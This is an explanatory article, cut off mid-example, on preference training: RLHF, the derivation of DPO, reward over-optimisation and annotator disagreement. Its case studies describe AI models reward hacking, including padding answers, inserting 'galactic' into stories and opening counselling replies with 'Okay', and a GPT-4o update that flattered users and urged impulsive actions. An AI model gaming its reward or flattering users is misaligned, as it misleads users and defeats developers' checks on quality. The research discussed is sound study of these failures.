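# Reward hacking and conflicting preferences as reasons for replacing reward-model RLHF with DPO and its successors

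## How preference training works with and without a reward model

A large language model is first trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities across an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Training on web pages fits the probabilities to what people write, which is not the same as what a user wants in reply to a question. Developers close much of this gap with preference training. People, or other models in their place, compare answers, and training then makes the kind of answer chosen more probable.

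The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It then trains the language model to score highly. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. People often give two reasons for switching from RLHF: language models learn to exploit errors in the score, and a single score cannot represent people who disagree. Whether switching solves either problem depends partly on how much of RLHF remains in DPO. A good deal remains, because DPO starts from the same objective and rearranges it.

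### Demonstrations, comparisons and scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Another copy stays frozen as the reference policy, and later training discourages the policy from drifting away from it.

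Next, the model writes several responses to one prompt and a labeller says which is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that people had trouble scoring responses consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, if the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, a labeller might choose a response about air molecules scattering short wavelengths over one that refers only vaguely to physics. At OpenAI, labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, over 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

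The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and response y. It can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. The labels contain no scores, so fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to people's choices.

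Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a 2026 course on RLHF, builds it up from strengths. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 is the strength of item 1 divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score lets the scores take any value, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

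P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these figures, since only gaps enter the formula. DPO depends on that fact.

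Fitting then means choosing the network's parameters so that the labels actually collected become as probable as possible. For one pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

with natural logarithms. A reward model that puts the chosen response ahead by 1 incurs a loss of 0.31 on the pair, and one that puts it behind by 1 incurs 1.31. This is ordinary two-way classification: which response did the labeller pick?

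### Maximising reward close to the reference policy

In the last stage the policy writes responses to further prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. The objective has two terms:

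maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π writes to them. KL divergence measures how far π has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y that π writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The notation π(y|x) means the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x. The divergence between the policy and the reference is zero when their distributions agree and positive otherwise. Because it is averaged over the policy's own responses, it grows large when the policy often writes text that the reference almost never would. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that it is easy to estimate by sampling responses from the policy, adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens under each model, and subtracting the reference's total from the policy's. The result is in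 nats if the logarithms are natural.

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some variety in the output and to stop the policy from moving to responses on which the reward model's scores are no longer valid, where over-optimisation can occur. In some runs, they chose a KL target of 6 or 10 nats in advance and adjusted β up or down during training until the policy settled at that target.

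Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for training models to act as agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the KL penalty. DPO requires it because its derivation divides by β, the penalty's coefficient.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began by asking which policy would maximise the RLHF objective if optimisation were perfect. Both of its terms are averages over responses from π, so they combine into one average, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing r/β as the logarithm of e^(r/β) folds everything into one ratio:

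minimise: average, over y from π, of log { π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)] }

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. It is not quite one, because that expression, summed over all responses, does not come to 1. Dividing it by its own sum repairs this. Call the sum Z(x), the normaliser:

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

and call the repaired distribution π_opt. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the reward, β and the reference. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

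π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Ziegler and colleagues had already written this formula in 2019, for a case where they knew the reward. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
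| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% |

At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, with a KL divergence of 0.30 nats. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.59 and the KL divergence to 1.06 nats.

Nobody can compute π_opt this way for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF gets around the difficulty by approaching the optimum through trial and error with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

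r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Any reward can therefore be recovered from its optimal policy, except for the term β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so this intractable term cancels. The probability that a human prefers one response to the other can then be written entirely in terms of two language models.

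The final step puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π_opt and fits it to the labels exactly as one would fit a reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

This is the DPO loss. The quantity β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] serves as the score and is known as the implicit reward. In the three-response example, where the true rewards were 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy at β = 1 has implicit rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 0.77, so the differences between the rewards are unchanged.

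So DPO does fit a reward model, hence its paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert remarks in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people often miss this. DPO removes the separate reward network and the reinforcement learning. Training needs only four log-probabilities per pair, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its two log-probabilities in advance and store them. The policy generates no responses during training. Later methods apply a different function to the same difference of implicit rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) groups DPO and these methods under the name "direct alignment algorithms", which can be shortened to "direct methods".

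### What the derivation assumes

DPO and RLHF share an optimum under three conditions.

DPO assumes that the labels come from one underlying reward through the Bradley-Terry model, as does RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model. This assumption requires preferences to be strongly consistent. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, the gap between A and C is 2, so labellers must prefer A to C 88% of the time. The assumption also treats all labellers as a single judge and counts disagreement between them as noise.

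Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's implicit reward can express any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Recovering the right reward from labels also requires coverage, meaning that the training responses represent those the policy might produce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines coverage using the ratio of the policy's probability of giving a response to the probability that the data source produces it. If a policy gives some response half the time and the data source produces it once in a thousand, the ratio is 500, and the labels contain little information about that response. Global coverage requires the average of this ratio, over the policy's responses, to stay below some constant C for every possible policy. Read literally, this is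 very demanding, because a policy could put all its probability on a single response, so every response must have at least a 1/C chance of appearing in the data. Partial coverage requires the bound only for the optimal policy. The full equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes global coverage.

The proof that minimising the DPO loss and maximising the RLHF objective give the same policy also assumes that π can be any distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions, and if π_opt is not among them, the guarantee no longer holds.

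### One pair, worked through

In this example, β is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, and the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52. Log-probabilities of whole responses are large negative numbers because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each less than 1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, the modelled chance that the labeller prefers the chosen response is 50%, and the loss is 0.69.

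After some training, the chosen response's log-probability has risen from −50 to −48 and the rejected one's has fallen from −52 to −57.

| | Reference | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −48 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −52 | −57 | −5 | −0.5 |

The gap between the implicit rewards, usually called the margin, is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7. The modelled preference is σ(0.7), or 67%, and the loss has fallen to 0.40. The policy is now about seven times as likely as the reference to write the chosen response, and about 1/150 as likely to write the rejected one.

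Each training step pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down. The size of the push is proportional to β and to the probability that the current policy, read as a reward model, assigns to the rejected response being the better one. That probability has fallen from 50% at the start to 33% now, so the push is weaker. It never disappears entirely, because the loss reaches zero only at an infinite margin. The loss depends only on the margin, so if the chosen log-probability had fallen by 3 and the rejected one by 10, the margin would still be 0.7 and the loss 0.40.

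The example also shows how β pulls the policy towards the reference even though training doesn't measure a KL divergence. At β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same changes would give a margin of 3.5, a modelled preference of 97% and a loss of 0.03. A policy with the higher β needs much smaller changes to fit the same label, because the two log-probabilities have to move apart by 1.4 instead of 7 to reach a margin of 0.7. In PPO, the penalty applies to newly generated responses at every step, and the developer can monitor the divergence and adjust β during training.

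### Offline and online training

The DPO loss doesn't specify where the two responses come from. In offline training, they come from a set fixed before training starts. In online training, the policy generates new responses as it trains and learns from judgements of them. Standard DPO is offline, while the last stage of RLHF is online and uses the reward model to judge the responses.

Ziegler and colleagues used "offline" and "online" differently, to describe when people labelled responses. In their offline runs, people judged only responses from the original model, and the reward model then stayed fixed. In their online runs, people kept judging new responses as the policy changed, and the team kept retraining the reward model. The policy trained on new responses in both cases.

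The responses in an offline dataset can be more or less similar to what the policy would write. In the original recipe for DPO, the reference policy writes both responses in every pair, so the data match the model that training starts from. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset of another model's responses. To reduce the mismatch this creates, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on only the chosen responses and use the result as the reference. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that most DPO training now uses preference labels from a strong language model rather than from people.

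An intermediate option is to train in rounds, each time sampling responses from the current policy, getting them labelled, and running DPO on the new pairs. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as turning DPO into an online algorithm. Removing the reward model and training offline are therefore separate decisions, although standard DPO does both.

### Win rates

The loss on the training pairs does not measure how good the policy's own responses are, so researchers measure that separately, most commonly with a win rate. Two models answer the same held-out prompts, and a judge picks the better answer to each. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's answer, so 50% means the two models are tied. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error from chance is about three percentage points either way.

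Ouyang and colleagues had human labellers compare each model's outputs with those of their largest supervised fine-tuned model. The DPO paper instead used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to compare outputs with texts from the dataset. For summarisation these were human-written summaries, and for dialogue they were the responses that labellers had chosen. Each prompt to GPT-4 contained the forum post or question and both candidates, in random order so that any bias towards the first would average out. It asked GPT-4 to compare the candidates in one sentence and then name a winner. The instructions defined a good summary as "both precise and concise". The paper also reports a study that checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of human raters.

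A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, so two win rates are comparable only if both match. In artificial tasks, researchers can use a known function instead of human judgments, such as a program that rates how positive a film review is. They generate the preference labels with this function, then score the trained policy with it. Plotting this true reward against the policy's KL divergence from the reference model shows how much reward each method achieves at a given divergence.

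## The two problems: exploited rewards and annotators who disagree

Plots of true reward against KL divergence show that as RLHF training continues, true quality rises at first, then levels off and falls, even though the reward model's score keeps climbing. Researchers call this over-optimisation, where optimising harder against an imperfect measure of quality lowers actual quality beyond some point. Reward hacking means exploiting specific errors in the measure, such as extra credit for long answers.

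The other problem is that the labels come from many people, and where those people want different things, a single score for each response has to favour some of them over others. This would remain true even if the reward model predicted the labels as well as any model could.

### How far a policy can move before quality falls

Measuring over-optimisation is expensive because people have to judge the policy's responses repeatedly as it changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT work, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as the chosen one. The team trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters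 on 90% of these labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy scores kept rising. The gold scores rose and then fell, following the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and R is the gain in gold reward. The constant a sets how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The team chose this formula because it fitted the curves best among several they tried, and did not derive it from theory. It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

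With a = 1 and b = 0.4, values picked only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |

The slope is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1. In the example, a/b − 1 is 1.5, so quality peaks at d = 4.5, or a KL divergence of 20. The policy is no better than before training when log d = a/b, which in the example is a KL divergence of 148. Whatever the constants, this KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times the one at the peak.

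Small changes in b have large effects. With b = 0.3, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 106, and the gain there is 3.1 instead of 1.8. In these experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so they allowed more optimisation before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

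Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but the same gold score. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, β sets where on the gold-score curve the policy ends up but doesn't raise the curve, so the developer still has to know where the peak is. The researchers could find the peak using the gold model, but a developer working with real people doesn't have one.

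The team also tested best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. This method generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gold reward then followed a slightly different formula, d(a − bd). The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods with no separate reward model.

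Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain that a developer can reach grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

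where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning how far the developer lets the policy move. While K is smaller than log M, allowing more movement improves quality. Past that point the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy any further. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 takes log M from 6.4 to 12.6. So 500 times as much data supports about twice the KL budget and, leaving constants aside, about 40% more gain.

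The data fit this pattern closely, but for the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as its square root. It is safer to conclude only that returns to more comparisons diminish very fast. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so they have not yet shown that the rule holds for PPO.

### Unfamiliar responses and spurious features

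Random noise in the reward model can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting high-scoring responses then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.75 points of true reward on average. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so there must be another cause.

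One possible explanation for the fall in quality is that the reward model scores unfamiliar responses wrongly. It learned from pairs of responses that the starting policy wrote, but as training changes the policy, it writes responses unlike any in those pairs. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model would learn to favor length, even in answers far longer than any it had seen, where extra length adds nothing or does harm. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this sort to account for most of the fall in quality, and mention that over-long answers were a problem in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup.

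Reward models also learn spurious features, which accompany quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model that favors length will do well on ordinary test pairs. A policy trained to maximize the score can then make its answers longer without making them more informative. Keeping the policy near the reference doesn't remove this error, because it affects even answers of normal length. Its effect on the curve should resemble that of noise, with quality rising less than the score.

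Correcting the two errors requires different data. Labels on the policy's current responses would correct the scores of unfamiliar ones. To break the link with length, a developer needs pairs in which the longer answer is not the better one, such as a short informative answer next to a long empty one. Gao and colleagues did not experimentally measure how much each error contributes, so their attribution is an interpretation of the curves.

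They did calculate what fresh labels might achieve. Suppose a developer splits training into k rounds of equal distance and trains a new reward model before each round. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the final gain increases by b · d · log k. In the example above, with d = 4.5, splitting the training into four rounds would add about 2.5 to a gain of 1.8. These are strong assumptions, and the increase is calculated from the formula, not measured. Because a stays the same, retraining would not reduce the losses that resemble noise.

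### The GPT-4o rollback

The labels in the gold-model experiments are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real labels can differ from what people want, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

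OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

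OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI hasn't published how much each change contributed, so we can't conclude from this case that the thumbs data alone caused the problem. Still, the case shows the limits of making the reward model more accurate. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a reward model that predicts thumbs perfectly will give flattery a high score. The user test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates.

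### Retraining the reward model on its known exploits

When the reward model is at fault, an obvious remedy is to collect the exploits and retrain the model to score them lower. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tries this, along with a method that works during training. Most of the team are at Sword Health, a health technology company.

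They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks, for 200 steps each. In clinical counselling, it wrote replies to patients, and the reward model was based on clinical psychologists' judgements. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was based on human preferences between stories. They estimated true quality with an outside benchmark for each task.

With the reward model alone, the reward score rose throughout training, while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. The exploits were easy to spot. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One habit spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the writing prompts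 came from rose from 1% to 59%.

The team's own method adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward, and can add one to a list of penalised habits. A third model checks every response against the list and subtracts half a point for each habit it finds.

| Task and training reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
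|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties slowed the decline and raised the peak, though scores still fell slightly by the end. One worry is that the same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark. When Kimi K3 judged it instead, the reward-only run still fell, from 3.85 to 3.54, and the run with penalties finished at 4.06.

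The retraining experiment covered counselling only. The team built about 15,000 new pairs using responses from the first round of policy training. The chosen response in each pair had none of the listed habits, and the rejected one had at least one. They added these pairs to the reward model's original set of roughly 30,000 examples, trained a new reward model, and ran the policy training again. The benchmark score rose and then fell as before, and most of the exploits were different from the first set.

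On held-out test pairs, the old reward model picked the right response 78.5% of the time and the new one 78.6%, so accuracy on a fixed test set did not reveal the new model's other weaknesses. However, the team retrained the model only once, and the new pairs contained no new human judgements. The team required each chosen response to have a high score from the old reward model, so some of that model's errors probably passed into the new data. The experiment is good evidence against patching a reward model once and then optimising hard against it, but weaker evidence about what repeated labelling by psychologists would achieve.

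### Error, conflicting people and conflicting criteria

A gold model gives the same answer every time, but human annotators disagree, and can do so for quite different reasons. One prompt in the preference data that Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI have studied is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses are 356 and 53 words long, and one labeller might pick the long one while another picks the short one.

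If two annotators disagree because one misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, the disagreement is labelling error, and asking again would probably bring a different label. If they have lasting tastes, one for thoroughness and one for brevity, the conflict is between people, and they would make the same choices tomorrow. If they had different instructions, for example one to judge usefulness and the other honesty, the conflict is between criteria, and the same person could have given either label.

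*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation because only systematic variation gives a model something to learn. Random error mostly increases the amount of data needed. When Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to flip a third of their labels, quality still grew with the number of comparisons in roughly the same way. Systematic conflict doesn't average out, because the two sides prefer different answers.

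In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) measured a conflict between criteria in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Labellers chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The team trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested all three on ordinary requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

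| Training data | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model resists jailbreaks but does no better than chance on helpfulness. A reward model trained on the mixed labels scores the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. Its input doesn't show which instruction the labeller was following, so it has to blend the two criteria. Developers who record the instruction can fit two reward models and decide openly how to combine them. Disagreement between people is harder to handle this way, because datasets often pool labels without recording who gave them.

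Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when comparisons are anonymous and labellers must pick a side, nobody can tell from the pooled labels alone which kind of disagreement they have. The same 50–50 split could arise because every labeller chose at random, because the population consists of two equal camps that are each completely certain, or because everyone thought the answers equally good and picked one only because they had to.

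Asking the same person twice helps distinguish lasting disagreement from random choice. If labellers split evenly into two camps with firm, opposite preferences, two different people disagree half the time, while one person asked twice always gives the same answer. If everyone chooses at random, the two answers differ half the time in both cases. In general, the gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement. Letting labellers answer "no preference" reveals ties. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on artificial data, but it gives a clear reason to doubt any claim about what people want that rests on single, forced, anonymous labels.

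### How often annotators disagree, and about what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been released only in aggregated form. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. By this count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences for opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

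Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so agreement was well above chance but far from perfect.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
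|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

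Most of the disagreement is about style or about what the prompt meant. The last row covers mistakes that some annotators missed and others thought unimportant, so even it isn't simply labelling error. The classification is weakened because researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses. The annotators did not label the same pair again, so one who seems to like long answers may only have chosen one that day.

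Length tops this list and was also the standard example of a feature that policies exploit. The two problems can make each other worse. If slightly more than half of annotators prefer the longer answer, a reward model learns a small bonus for length, and optimisation then produces long answers for everyone, including the many who wanted short ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models' scores reflect such splits only weakly. They trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict annotators' combined helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences in both directions. A policy trained on those scores gets nearly as much reward for taking a side in a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

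Newer data show similar levels of disagreement, and also show how much the measured level depends on the options labellers are given. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels for each pair. All three agreed on 39% of pairs and all three differed on 8%, compared with 6% and 38% expected from random choice. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers and dropped the one who agreed least with the rest. The remaining five reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, a measure similar to kappa. On 63% of the pairs they judged differently, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, they mostly picked the same one. Without a tie option, much of this mild indifference would have looked like opposition.

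People can also find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject answers to 107 prompts about local life. Three people judged the three answers to each prompt. The paper's opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three people.

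That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The result does show that picking a single winner throws away answers most people would accept, but not that the acceptances follow cultural lines. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, since Chua and colleagues describe some of them as reflecting coherent local or cultural points of view.

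Some labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever was in front of them. Labellers also interpret instructions differently. For example, one takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same label if asked again, so repeating questions wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding, and clearer instructions would be needed to correct it.

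When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from two existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The outcome therefore depends on which annotators a developer keeps. This doesn't establish which verdicts are right, and filtering for consistency could also remove people who were thinking hard about difficult cases.

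Better datasets would make these distinctions easier. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which includes 2,582 prompts that were each labelled by at least ten people. In this dataset, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. It also has more labels per person than earlier datasets, which helps show whether someone's choices follow a stable pattern.

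### How one reward adds up mixed preferences

When people do have conflicting preferences, fitting a single reward to their labels settles the conflict by a rule, whether or not the developer chose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by what voting theorists call the Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each response wins against the others. This result assumes that every pair of responses to a prompt is equally likely to appear in the data, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can assign any scores.

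The reason lies in what the fit has to match. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score a little brings no improvement. For response y, apart from a small technical term, that condition says

sum over other responses z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over other responses z of (share of labellers who prefer y to z)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the number y actually gets. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, and since predicted and actual wins match, it also has more actual wins. So scores and win shares rank the responses in the same order.

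The Borda count can overrule a majority. If 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins the count even though 60% prefer A to B.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to everything else. Without C in the dataset, A would have come first. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other options the developer included.

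It also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this weakness, which voting theorists have long known about.

Whether the Borda count is a bad rule depends on how annotators disagree. If individual departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, then under mild conditions the fitted reward ranks responses by their average value to people. Labelling error may come close to meeting these requirements. When a particular group cares a great deal about particular responses, however, the fitted reward may no longer rank responses by average value.

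Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. Trained on their labels, the chatbot mentions the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but deprives a minority of information they need to afford college.

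### Two responses, with numbers

The same thing can happen with only two responses. Suppose a person picks A over B with probability σ(s × (utility of A − utility of B)), where utility is how much a response is worth to that person and s is how strongly differences in utility affect their choices. Suppose also that s = 5, that 60% of people prefer A by 0.4 in utility, and that 40% prefer B by 1.0.

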